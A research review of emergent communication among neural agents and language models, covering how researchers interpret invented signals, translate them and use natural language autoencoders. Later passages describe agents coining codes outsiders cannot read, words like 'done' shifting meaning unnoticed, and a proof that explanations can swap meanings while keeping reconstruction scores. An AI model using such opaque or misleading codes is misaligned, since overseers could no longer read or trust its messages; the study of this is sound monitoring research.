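The last column shows that a hearer with the same design could find an object by its colour when given a description such as "brown cylinder". A speaker trained separately to produce these descriptions got 93% of them completely right in the colour scenes. Both networks could therefore deal with colour, but they rarely invented a shared code for it.

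The colour scenes also had the most distractors, so the experiment does not show whether the number of objects or their similarity made the task harder. Künkele and Dobnik leave interpreting the messages to future work. Success in the colour scenes suggests that a message carried information about colour, but it might have encoded something related, such as how bright the object looked.

### Supplied words and fixed perception

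In most of these games, the agents' representations change while they invent signals, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) separated the two by fixing perception and supplying the words. The learners saw images through a fixed DINOv2 network. They received five example images for each of three nonsense words, such as "slithy" and "mimsy", and then had to choose the right word for new images. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

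A simple learner that averaged the examples of each word was right 94% of the time when a word covered a single kind of object, such as frogs. Accuracy fell to 85% for words that covered two kinds close together in DINOv2's representations, 65% for two kinds further apart and 53% for two very distant kinds. Other learning methods gave similar results. Having fewer examples of each kind does not explain the decline from 85% to 53%, since all those words split their five examples between two kinds.

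Things that look alike are often related in meaning, so Vera tested visual similarity and closeness in meaning separately on 100 pairs of object kinds. It measured closeness in meaning using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts by type.

| Pair of kinds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Close in appearance and meaning | 87.6% |
| Close in appearance only | 87.7% |
| Close in meaning only | 82.4% |
| Distant in both | 82.2% |

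Closeness in meaning made no measurable difference once Vera accounted for appearance. "Appearance" here means distance in DINOv2's representations, which may not match how similar two things look to a person. If symbol 7 had been one of these words, the learners would have learned it most easily when its examples were close together in DINOv2's representations, whether or not they were all animals.

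Agents with the same vision network may also agree without much help from language. When Vera taught several learners the same words from different examples, the group's agreed word was correct 98% of the time without interaction and 100% after they exchanged feedback. Vera decided what each word covered, so the study cannot show which meanings agents would choose for themselves. In Dessì and colleagues' experiment with unaltered pictures, sharing a vision network roughly doubled the agents' success on noise.

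### Telling candidate properties apart

A researcher can test whether symbol 7 tracks animals, brown things or bright upper corners by changing one property at a time. The researcher first stops the networks from learning, so that the test does not alter the language, then recolours the dog white and checks whether the speaker still sends symbol 7. This test can miss properties that substitute for each other. If the speaker sends symbol 7 for anything that is brown or has a bright upper corner, removing one property when both are present does not change the symbol. Changing just one property is also hard, since a white dog is brighter than a brown one.

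In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) tested whether signals could express number. The speaker and hearer saw different pictures with the same number of dots, from one to five. To keep the agents from relying on the total area of the dots, the researchers made the dots cover between 5% and 10% of every picture. The agents succeeded in about 95% of games, and Mihai and colleagues conclude that the signals express number independently of other visual features. But within this range of total area, pictures with more dots tend to have smaller dots, so the signals could partly reflect dot size. In another version, the speaker drew a sketch instead of sending symbols, and the size of the sketch varied with how widely the dots were spread.

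When there were more dots than in any training example, the speaker usually reused its message for the highest number it had been trained on. That message might have meant "five or more" or "very small dots", and the game had not required the agents to distinguish the two.

Researchers can separate properties that normally go together by testing agents on combinations that never occurred in training. In the study with lists of attributes, Lazaridou and colleagues tested agents that could use up to ten symbols per message. The agents succeeded 82% of the time with ordinary objects they had not seen before, 47% with objects that combined attributes in unnatural ways, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels, and 43% with objects whose attributes were completely random. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The messages may have depended on attributes that usually occur together, or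 the networks may have performed poorly because the input was so unfamiliar. Success would not be conclusive either, because a single familiar attribute is enough to identify an object if none of the distractors has it.

Harder distractors can remove every difference except the one under test. If the dog and the sofa are both brown and both appear under a bright upper corner, "brown" and "bright upper corner" no longer help the hearer pick out the dog, but "animal" does. A hearer that fails may not have learned that symbol 7 means "animal", or it may be unable to tell a dog from a sofa. Künkele and Dobnik's comparison with human-language descriptions can help separate these explanations. Even when the hearer succeeds, it may be relying on another difference, such as fur.

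The researcher can also alter the message, for example by replacing symbol 7 with another symbol. If the hearer still makes the same choice, it may be ignoring the message. A cruder test is to remove the communication channel altogether and see whether the agents do worse. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* warns against this test, because the parts of the network added for the channel may have helped the agents learn without carrying any messages.

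Replacing a symbol can show that it affects the hearer, but not which property it stands for. To find the property, the researcher could send symbol 7 and have the hearer choose between pictures of a white cat and a brown sofa, neither with a bright upper corner. If the hearer repeatedly picks the animal across many such pairs, the symbol probably means "animal", or something closely related, to the hearer. The researcher would need to test the speaker separately, because it might be sending symbol 7 whenever the upper corner is bright.

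## What an outside observer can recover

A researcher who recolours the dog or replaces symbol 7 is experimenting on the agents. Other people may only be able to watch the agents, or may have only a log of their messages. How much they can recover depends on their evidence and on what they need a translation for.

### Playing, watching and reading

Suppose a population of agents uses "tomiru" for red objects, and three people want to learn the word. The first, a participant, joins the agents' game, tries words out and receives corrections. The second, an observer, sees every message and the scene in which an agent sent it. The third, a reader, has only the messages.

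| Position | Evidence | Meanings this evidence can exclude | Meanings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Messages, scenes and partners' responses to the participant's own messages | Any that make a wrong prediction in a scene the participant can arrange | Indistinguishable meanings |
| Observer | Messages and scenes, including scenes where agents could have used a word but did not | Any that make a wrong prediction in a scene that happens to occur | Indistinguishable meanings, and any that coincided in every scene so far |
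| Reader | Which symbols occur, how often, in what order and with which others | Any that do not fit these patterns, given assumptions about what the agents discuss | Most others |

If every red object the observer has seen was also near, "tomiru" could mean "red" or "near". A participant can test this by saying "tomiru" when a distant red ball and a nearby blue block are in view, and seeing which one the partner picks. Quine's linguist needed to ask questions for the same reason. But two partners can succeed in every game and still interpret a signal differently. Kondylidis and colleagues point out that most studies do not check for such differences as long as the agents coordinate.

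A reader might find "tomiru lepa", "sodipa lepa" and "kelu lepa" in the log, but never "tomiru sodipa". This suggests that "tomiru", "sodipa" and "kelu" are alternatives, perhaps values of one attribute, but they could as easily be shapes as colours. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) uses automatic methods to look for this kind of structure in agents' messages. Structure alone does not determine meanings, because if two symbols are equally common and occur in the same combinations, swapping their meanings would leave the log unchanged. To narrow down the meanings, the reader needs other information, such as that the agents were describing photographs.

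In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier learned to identify an agent's situation from the symbols the agent sent. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% with a code the researchers had designed. The paper concludes that the agents' own code was relevant to the task but opaque. The 58% score clearly supports relevance, but it is weaker evidence of opacity because the classifier could choose only among situations the researchers had defined. It would do badly if the code were vague, but also if the code precisely described something other than those situations.

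*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules of meaning from agents' messages, and notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret such messages.

### The argument that interpretation must fail

Some philosophers doubt that more evidence would be enough. Their reasons combine into an argument with three premises.

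1. The way agents use a signal does not settle what it means.
2. Agents may divide the world into categories that people do not have.
3. Signals depend on one another for their meanings, so a translator can protect a wrong translation of one signal by changing the translations of others.
4. Therefore, no translation is uniquely correct.

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) applies Quine's argument to neural networks. He thinks people will only ever have partial interpretations of these networks, and that the hope of explaining them completely is "undoubtedly in vain".

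#### Does use leave meaning open?

Demichelis describes an image classifier that labeled snowy landscapes "wolf" because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. He treats this as Quine's problem, but a photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether the label tracks wolves or snow. Most of the rival translations of "gavagai", such as food or a coming storm, can be tested in a similar way.

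Translating a word as "undetached rabbit part" predicts the same usage as translating it as "rabbit". One reply is to treat the two translations as synonyms, at least if no situation the speakers encounter could separate them. A person who picked the wrong one would deal with those speakers just as successfully. An observer could present the speakers with a situation far outside their experience, but their answer might extend the word in a new way rather than show what it had meant all along.

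Another reply is to look inside the speaker, which researchers can do with artificial agents. Suppose an agent has one internal variable that responds to animal parts and another that responds to whole animals. A severed tail would activate only the variable for parts, so an observer can tell the variables apart even though both translations of "gavagai" always fit the same scenes. The observer can then check which variable is active when the agent uses the word.

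A sceptic can answer that the variables need interpreting too. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a related objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to read a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes from its internal processes, ideally as a continuous log of its thoughts. On one influential view, a system's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. The abstract argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes might do this equally well, and then there would be no single correct log to recover.

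An agent that opens a box might want an apple and believe the box contains one, or want a pear and believe it contains a pear. Offering it both fruits would probably show which it wants. The abstract concerns interpretations that remain tied after every such test, but it gives no example from an actual system. It leaves researchers two ways to avoid such ties: rejecting this view of what attitudes are, or justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

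#### Could agents have meanings that people lack?

Agents can divide the world in unfamiliar ways. No English word covers the range of values that "bogezi" describes in the credit card data, but a person can still state that range exactly. The lack of a matching word therefore doesn't by itself prevent translation.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider cases that would be harder to put into words. In one, an AI system searches medical records, weather data and other data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. People may have no concept that covers all three, but they at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. They could perhaps learn the category from examples or find a similar one of their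 own.

Observers could lack even that starting point. Suppose an AI system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods. It gradually adopts strange geometries, mixes space with time and politics, and gives its symbols meanings that depend on the whole map. Eventually people might not recognise the result as a map at all. Output in English could also have such alien content, because a system could use English words to express something else.

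Cappelen and Dever do not think Quine's method would necessarily help. People might find that none of their categories match the system's. The method also relies on the speaker having beliefs, desires or rational aims, and an AI system may have none of these. Even so, they describe two ways to communicate with such a system.

- **Bridging** means finding a human concept that corresponds to the alien one without being identical. It may be similar, or may capture part of the content, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. It may also play a related role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so a listener who treats one as the other will usually manage.
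- **Integration** means adopting the system's concept under a new word. "Gloobish" could be defined as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Alternatively, people could let "gloobish" mean whatever property the system in fact picks out, without making the system part of the definition.

Integration lets people talk about the property, but it does not guarantee that they understand it. Someone who has to check the red light each time can't predict which objects will be gloobish. Cappelen and Dever describe much of their discussion as exploratory, and argue that alien content is possible, not that any existing system has it. In the referential games described so far, the signals at least serve a familiar purpose, picking out one thing from several.

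Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, are also wary of inferring shared concepts from shared words. They note that followers of Aristotle and Newton both spoke of "motion" but could hardly debate it, because Aristotle's theory explained changes of quality and Newton's explained the movement of projectiles. They conclude that playing a language game with a partner does not guarantee access to the partner's concepts. Their example also shows how much translation can achieve, because they explain the difference in ordinary English.

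#### Do connections between words protect mistakes?

Quine's linguist can keep "rabbit part" as a translation by also changing the translation of "is the same as". Most of the languages in these experiments have no such expression, so a translator can neither use it to test a translation like "rabbit part" nor reinterpret it to keep that translation.

Connections between words can expose translation mistakes as well as hide them. If someone translates "tomiru" as "near", that meaning has to fit "tomiru lepa" and every other message containing the word. The more varied the messages, the more adjustments a wrong translation needs. Other messages can also supply missing evidence, as the questions in Kottur and colleagues' game would for anyone translating the replies.

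#### What the conclusion rules out

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that more than one translation may be correct, not that every translation is useless. If two translations agree in every possible situation, someone predicting which object an agent will choose can use either. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know why the agent acted, because two incompatible sets of beliefs and desires cannot both be the explanation.

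For prediction, the greater danger is a translation that has been right so far but will fail in a new situation, because the observer has too little evidence rather than because meaning is indeterminate. For example, translating a signal as "animal" would fail this way if the agents were really responding to a bright upper corner of the image.

### Translating by matching beliefs

To translate agents' messages, researchers need a working definition of when two expressions mean the same thing. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes that a message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The agents in this study exchanged lists of 64 numbers, a code the researchers called neuralese.

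A listener's beliefs after a message follow from Bayes' rule, so the probability of each situation is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the speaker would send that message in it. Andreas and colleagues calculated these beliefs for neuralese from a model of how the agents choose messages, and for English from a model of what people said when playing the same game. They then chose the English phrase whose resulting beliefs were closest to those produced by the message, averaged over contexts.

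The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between two sets of beliefs, and is zero when they are identical. In one example, a language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener who hears "hexagon" knows the shape. "Many" leaves two equally likely shapes, one of them the hexagon, so its distance from "hexagon" is ln 2, or about 0.69. "Few" excludes the hexagon, so its distance is infinite. The best translation of "hexagon" is therefore "many".

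That translation is not always the best one for completing a task. Suppose the speaker is describing the hexagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked with its size. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, and the other shape with many sides is small. "Few" would lead the listener to pull the right lever, but with a false belief about the shape. "Many" would be true, but the listener would have to guess the size. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

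They also proved a limit on how much this choice can reduce the reward, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the listener always takes the best action given its beliefs, and that the translation's distance is at most D.

1. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two sets of beliefs give to any event differ by at most √(D/2), on average across contexts.
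2. Replacing one set of beliefs with the other therefore changes the expected reward of an action by at most √(D/2).
3. The translation can make the right action look worse by this amount and a wrong action look better by the same amount. The total loss is at most 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

If D is 0.005, the listener loses at most 0.1. When D reaches 0.5, that limit rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. The distance from "hexagon" to "many" is more than 0.5.

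Andreas and colleagues compared their method with a more direct one, which picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send the message. The two methods can give different translations. If the agents describe colours by lightness while most people describe them by hue, the direct method may translate a message about dark colours as "blue", whereas their method, which matches beliefs, can return "dark" even if people rarely say it.

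*Translating Neuralese* tests both methods with colours, photographs of birds and a driving game in which two drivers must reach their destinations without seeing each other. In each test, a listener received a translated message and had to decide which of two situations the speaker had been in. The human listener was simulated from data on people. The paper reports these scores, where guessing would give 50%.

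| Speaker and listener | Translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | none | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to simulated person | none | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person | direct | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to simulated person | matching beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent | direct | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Person to agent | matching beliefs | 73% | 60% | 61% |

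Matching beliefs did better in every case. With colours, the simulated listener understood the agents' translated messages slightly better than it understood people's own messages. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way to describe colours, and that the translation preserved it.

The driving results are much weaker. The simulated person scored 57%, only seven points above guessing. The researchers also replayed human drivers' moves and messages to an agent, which completed 67% of these games with either method and 64% with random translations. Success in the driving game is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

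The method always returns the closest phrase on a fixed list, even if no phrase on it expresses the agents' concept. For birds, the list had only 50 two-word phrases. A large distance would show that the match was poor, so a careful user would check the distance as well as the translation.

Treating each message as a unit also hides any internal structure. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, matched agents' messages with human descriptions that were true of the same things. They found simple mathematical operations on the messages that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or". An observer could use such an operation to turn a message meaning "red" into one meaning "not red", and to predict what a message means before seeing an agent use it.

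### Translating without paired examples

Andreas and colleagues said they had no parallel data because nobody had translated the agents' messages into English. But the English phrases they used came from people playing the same games as the agents. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy and colleagues count messages and phrases from the same games as paired data, and set out to translate without such data.

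The agents played a referential game with everyday photographs. The speaker described the target in six symbols from a set of 64, and the hearer had to find it among ten images. The researchers collected the messages and trained a translation system in three steps.

1. The system learned English from a large body of text.
2. It continued training on the agents' messages, without any indication of which photograph each message described.
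3. It learned to repair corrupted sentences in both languages, and to translate a sentence into the other language and back so that the original returned.

The system also trained on English captions for photographs from the same collection. The captions were not matched to the messages, but they provided information about what people usually write about such pictures. A reader who has only the messages lacks this information.

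Levy and colleagues varied the distractors and trained agents separately for each version. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions from 0 to 100. Each photograph had five captions, and they used the closest one. They also used CLIP, a network that rates how well a text matches an image.

| Distractors | Hearer finds the target | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
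| Nine different categories, none of them the target's | 78% | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| Same category as the target, such as other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| Same broader category, such as other animals | 77% | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Varied distractors seem to have improved the BLEU score. When every distractor came from a different category, agents could find the target by its category, which captions also tend to mention. The score was lowest in games with distractors from the same broader category, where agents used more of their symbols and sent less predictable messages.

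But similarity alone does not explain the order, because the games with the most similar distractors came second. These games used a smaller, more predictable set of symbols, which Levy and colleagues suggest made translation easier. The differences in CLIP scores between the trained groups are within the margin of error, so the ranking depends on the comparison with captions.

A translation can score well without saying what the agents meant. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents shown ten photographs of giraffes relied on details such as camera angle, background and the size of the animal, which captions rarely mention. If agents use one message for a tall shape against a pale sky, and most photographs that fit are of giraffes, the translation "a giraffe standing in a field" will score well. The system will have learned which photographs go with the message, but not which property the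 agents use to choose the message.

Some of the translations' score may also come from reading like captions. Translations of the untrained agents' messages contained no phrases from the training captions, so they were easy to beat. A stricter comparison would score the good translations against the wrong photographs. The translations also contained invented details, such as "and a mouse" in an otherwise suitable description of a picture without one. Real captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations covered less than a third of the distance from the untrained agents' score to that of real captions.

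A low score does not show that messages are meaningless or untranslatable either. The same method scored only 5.7 when translating Chinese captions into English, although such captions can clearly be translated. Levy and colleagues suggest that the score may be low because there were fewer Chinese captions.

One proposal is to test translations on the agents themselves. The system would translate a message into English and back, and the hearer would try to find the target from the result. Success would show that the English had preserved what the hearer needed. The test would be harder if the English came from a person describing an unusual picture, because the system could not rely on what captions usually mention.

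Any such dictionary might also have to be rebuilt for each new group of agents. Translation scores on the same photographs were almost uncorrelated between languages from different training runs, which Levy and colleagues take as a sign that each run produces its own language.

### People who use the agents' signals

If agents could communicate with people, much of this translation would be unnecessary. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) describes such communication as a fundamental goal of the field. One approach is to connect the agents' code to human language, as Lazaridou and colleagues, who also experimented with invented symbols, did. Another is to test how well people can use the invented code.

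*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) describes a test of whether people could guess the meaning of a signal they had never seen. Agents learned ten signals for ten kinds of image, such as animals and vehicles, and each signal was a point on a plane. Participants saw eight of the points with English labels. They then saw another point without a label and chose which of two images it referred to. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

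The participants could do this with little knowledge of the code. One image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so they only had to notice whether the new point lay among the animals or the vehicles. The agents' rewards had also encouraged this grouping, because confusing two animals reduced the reward less than confusing an animal with a vehicle. The result shows that people can use the structure of a code once they have some labels, but not that they could have found the labels themselves.

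In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues had people play a game with an agent, without labels for the signals. A child was lost on a grid, and a parent had up to 20 steps to find it. The child could send one signal per round to indicate its location. Each person played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with an agent in the other role. As the child, the person chose a signal and then watched a replay of the parent's route.

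Half the participants used signals that the agents had arranged in a space, where neighbouring signals tended to refer to neighbouring parts of the grid. The other half saw the same layout of buttons, but the researchers removed this structure by shuffling which button stood for which signal.

Of 106 people who signed up, 76 provided usable results. The parent needed an average of 12.7 steps with structured signals and 13.6 with unstructured ones. The difference was clear when the person was the child (13.1 steps against 14.5), but not when the person was the parent.

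Karten and colleagues conclude that people learned the language, mainly on the evidence that they made decisions faster as the session went on. People playing the child sped up more with structured signals. But people could also have become faster by getting used to the controls, and the researchers did not directly observe teams improving with practice. The layout of the structured signals also gave clues to their meanings from the start. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people can recover a structured code by playing than that such a code is easier to use.

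The agents had trained only with one another, so the human partners had to do most of the adapting. Rane and colleagues argue that people refine shared concepts by adjusting to each other, and that AI systems should be able to do the same. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes an experiment that allows mutual adjustment. Fifteen people each learned an artificial language of 15 random words and then used it in a referential game with a language model. Another 30 people played in pairs, to allow comparison with languages used only by people.

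In a second experiment, Karten and colleagues translated the agents' messages for human participants. Each person drove a car through a junction without seeing the other cars, which the agents controlled. Because a single signal could refer to several places, the researchers displayed warning triangles showing how likely each square was to contain another car, instead of translating the signal into a word or a location. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, this is a form of bridging that conveys the signal's ambiguity along with its content.

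People crossed safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages all the time, 80.1% when they sent about half as many, and 79.1% when they sent about 30% as many. Fewer messages seem to have made the translation easier to use. But all the participants received messages, so the experiment did not measure how much the messages helped compared with having none.

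## New conventions between models trained on human language

Most of the agents described so far began without a language. Two language models that work together have already been trained on English, so an observer who finds "red" in their messages can make a good first guess at its meaning, which was not possible with "tomiru". The guess can still be wrong, because models can use words differently from ordinary English.

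Models trained on human language can invent words, give familiar words new uses, or shorten their messages by leaving out what both partners know. An observer who reads an invented word such as "blorple" at least knows that a meaning is missing. But if two models that write software together come to say "done" when work is ready for checking, an observer who takes the word in its usual sense will notice nothing until unchecked work causes trouble. A shortened message such as "Same as the last one" is in plain English, but nobody can act on it without the earlier messages.

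### Agreement with nothing to name

Language models can settle on a shared word even when nobody tells them to form a group convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a version of the Naming Game with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each game, two agents each picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if not. The prompt listed an agent's last five games but did not mention a population. With three of the four models tested, every agent was choosing the same letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

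Unlike the agents in the simplest Naming Game, language models start with preferences. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start.

A preference can also develop during the games. In one test with only two letters, M and Q, agents showed no clear preference at first, but they responded differently to equivalent experiences with each letter. After one pair of failed games, they chose M 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped throughout that history, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences can bias a whole population towards one letter. A large enough minority that always used the other letter could overturn the convention, but it had to be larger when the convention was the favoured letter.

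The letters do not refer to anything, so the hearer has no meaning to guess, and an observer who sees every agent write M has learned the whole convention. The experiment tests how a population comes to agree when there is no uncertainty about reference.

### Names for unfamiliar things

Robots exploring the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa might find things that have no name in any language. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had such missions in mind in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), where agents named AI-generated pictures of strange creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent combined the vision network CLIP, a private memory of which words went with which pictures, and a text-only language model that chose the words.

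The speaker picked a picture and produced an invented word for it. The hearer received the same picture and chose a word from its own vocabulary. The game succeeded if the words matched, and both agents then adjusted their confidence in the words they had used. In one run with five agents and five pictures, the first success came at round 35 and the last failure at round 165.

The researchers tested populations of two to twenty agents with three to ten pictures, running each combination 20 times. All combinations reached at least 95% agreement. Two agents with three pictures needed 16 games on average, while twenty agents with ten pictures needed 4,572. Each agent in the larger group also needed more practice, about 46 games per picture compared with 5 in the smaller group.

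These words name something, but the game removes most of the uncertainty about what they name. The hearer sees the picture the speaker chose and does not have to decide whether the word means that particular creature, its kind or its rough skin. The game succeeds under any of these readings as long as both agents produce the same word.

The system also links each invented word to the nearest English words in CLIP's representations, such as "rock" or "creature", which gives people a starting point for interpreting it. But the links reflect how CLIP represents the pictures, which may differ from how the agents would use the word in a new situation. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues chose unfamiliar pictures so that existing knowledge could not bias the naming. The links to English still depend on that knowledge, since CLIP can place a strange object near "rock" only because it has learned what rocks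 look like.

### Invented words and shorter messages

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used a referential game to test four models that process pictures and text: GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick. Speaker and hearer saw the same ten images in different orders. The images were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

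Some models invented words without being asked when they had to describe the target in a single word. New words made up 46% of GPT-4o's descriptions of flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for scenes of shapes. They included "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for photographs and "Varok" for a scene of shapes. A person can split "Surfdog" into familiar words, but not "Varok". GPT-4o invented no words when it was allowed to use three.

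An invented word may not communicate anything. Pixtral invented words for 75% of the flags, but the hearer found the target in only 9% of those games, about the rate for guessing.

The researchers next told speakers to invent a concise language for the ten images. GPT-4o's glossaries averaged about 11 entries, close to one per image. "Twinstar", for example, stood for two green stars on a striped flag. Some entries built on others, such as "snarp", which meant a "zorp" and a "plok" close together. With messages of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs found the right flag 89% of the time in the new language and 79% in ordinary English.

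That comparison counts only the characters in the message. A hearer that receives the glossary also reads a list of definitions in English, and the speaker writes a new list for each set of images. The new language would save effort overall only if the partners reused the same glossary many times.

Fifteen people then played as hearers with invented flags, without the glossary. They chose correctly 85% of the time when GPT-4o used up to five words of ordinary English, but 43% when it used one word of its concise language. GPT-4o as hearer scored 97% and 71%, respectively. Message length may explain part of the drop, since GPT-4o's success with ordinary English in the earlier games also fell, from 94% with five words to 78% with one. People still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because many of the new words contain English ones. Carmeli and colleagues also found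 that, when instructed, models can produce messages that outsiders struggle to interpret.

### Familiar words that only some partners share

People who repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other soon agree on short names for them. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 does the same. In each round, one partner described one of ten tangrams, figures made from simple geometric pieces, and the other tried to pick it out. The partners then swapped roles. Each figure came up five times in 50 rounds. The final data came from 109 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

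| Pair | Correct, first ten rounds | Correct, last ten rounds | Words per description, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The copies of GPT-5 started badly, so their later success came from playing the games and not just from being the same model. They reused more of their earlier wording than people did, but they hardly shortened their descriptions. They also mostly described the geometry, whereas people tended to use comparisons, such as "the ice skater".

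To test whether this difference in style caused the trouble in mixed pairs, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. A description might then shrink from a long account of arms and triangles to "leaping dancer". Mixed pairs now sent messages as short as those between people, and 59% of the participants took GPT-5 for a person. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Pairs of GPT-5 copies given the same instructions were brief and highly accurate.

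Both partners in a mixed pair know what "leaping dancer" means in English, but they may disagree about which figure looks like one. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, which would explain why two people or two copies of a model can share a short name that a mixed pair cannot.

Jones and colleagues cite two other experiments with different results. In one, by Zeng and colleagues, pairs of models became less accurate over the rounds. One partner did all the describing, so exchanging roles may matter for language models as it did for simpler agents, although the images also differed. In the other, by Vaduguru and colleagues, a model formed conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and short messages.

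*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that models succeed in such games without forming agreements specific to a partner. People shorten a description by the second time they use it, while the models shorten theirs only a little, perhaps because their training rewards only success. The paper also cautions against applying results from these games to open-ended communication.

### Describing a model's activations in English

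Further training can also change how models use English with each other. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models trained to communicate about a third model's activations. An activation is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of the text the model is processing, and people cannot read it. One model in the pair, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the description.

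Researchers check whether a description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild the activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes and so the description can't be checked directly, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned the reconstruction check into a training method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

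1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes an explanation of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers.
3. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer these numbers are to the original activation, and the reconstructor adjusts to bring them closer.

This is a language game in which the hearer must reproduce the target. Reconstruction scores run from 0, for always guessing the average activation, to 1, for perfect recovery. Before the game, the researchers trained both models on summaries of the text that had produced the activations, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The game raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

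The goal of reconstruction does not require the explanations to be in readable English. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The summaries gave the pair a human language to start from, and a further penalty discouraged the pair from drifting away from that language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by changing the explanations in ways that should preserve their meaning. Rewording them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. But many specific claims in the explanations were false. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring activations.

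They also edited explanations to see how the model under study would respond. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and when it did, Claude tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

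Another experiment makes it less likely that the reconstructor just pushed Claude towards any word that appeared in the edited text. Claude had been giving even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude give odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not contain the word "odd".

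### Why a good reconstruction can mislead a reader

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the explanations correctly.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a conversation about Python and (0, 1) from one about JavaScript. The verbaliser writes the correct word for each, and the reconstructor turns each word back into an activation, with some error. The score is the cosine between the original activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

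The verbaliser could instead write "JavaScript" wherever it used to write "Python", and vice versa. The reconstructor would then swap the two words back before doing anything else.

| Conversation | Activation | Original explanation | After the swap | Reconstruction, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | (1, 0) | "Python" | "JavaScript" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
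| JavaScript | (0, 1) | "JavaScript" | "Python" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The reconstructions are identical, so the swap cannot change the score. But a person who reads the explanations as English goes from being right every time to being wrong every time.

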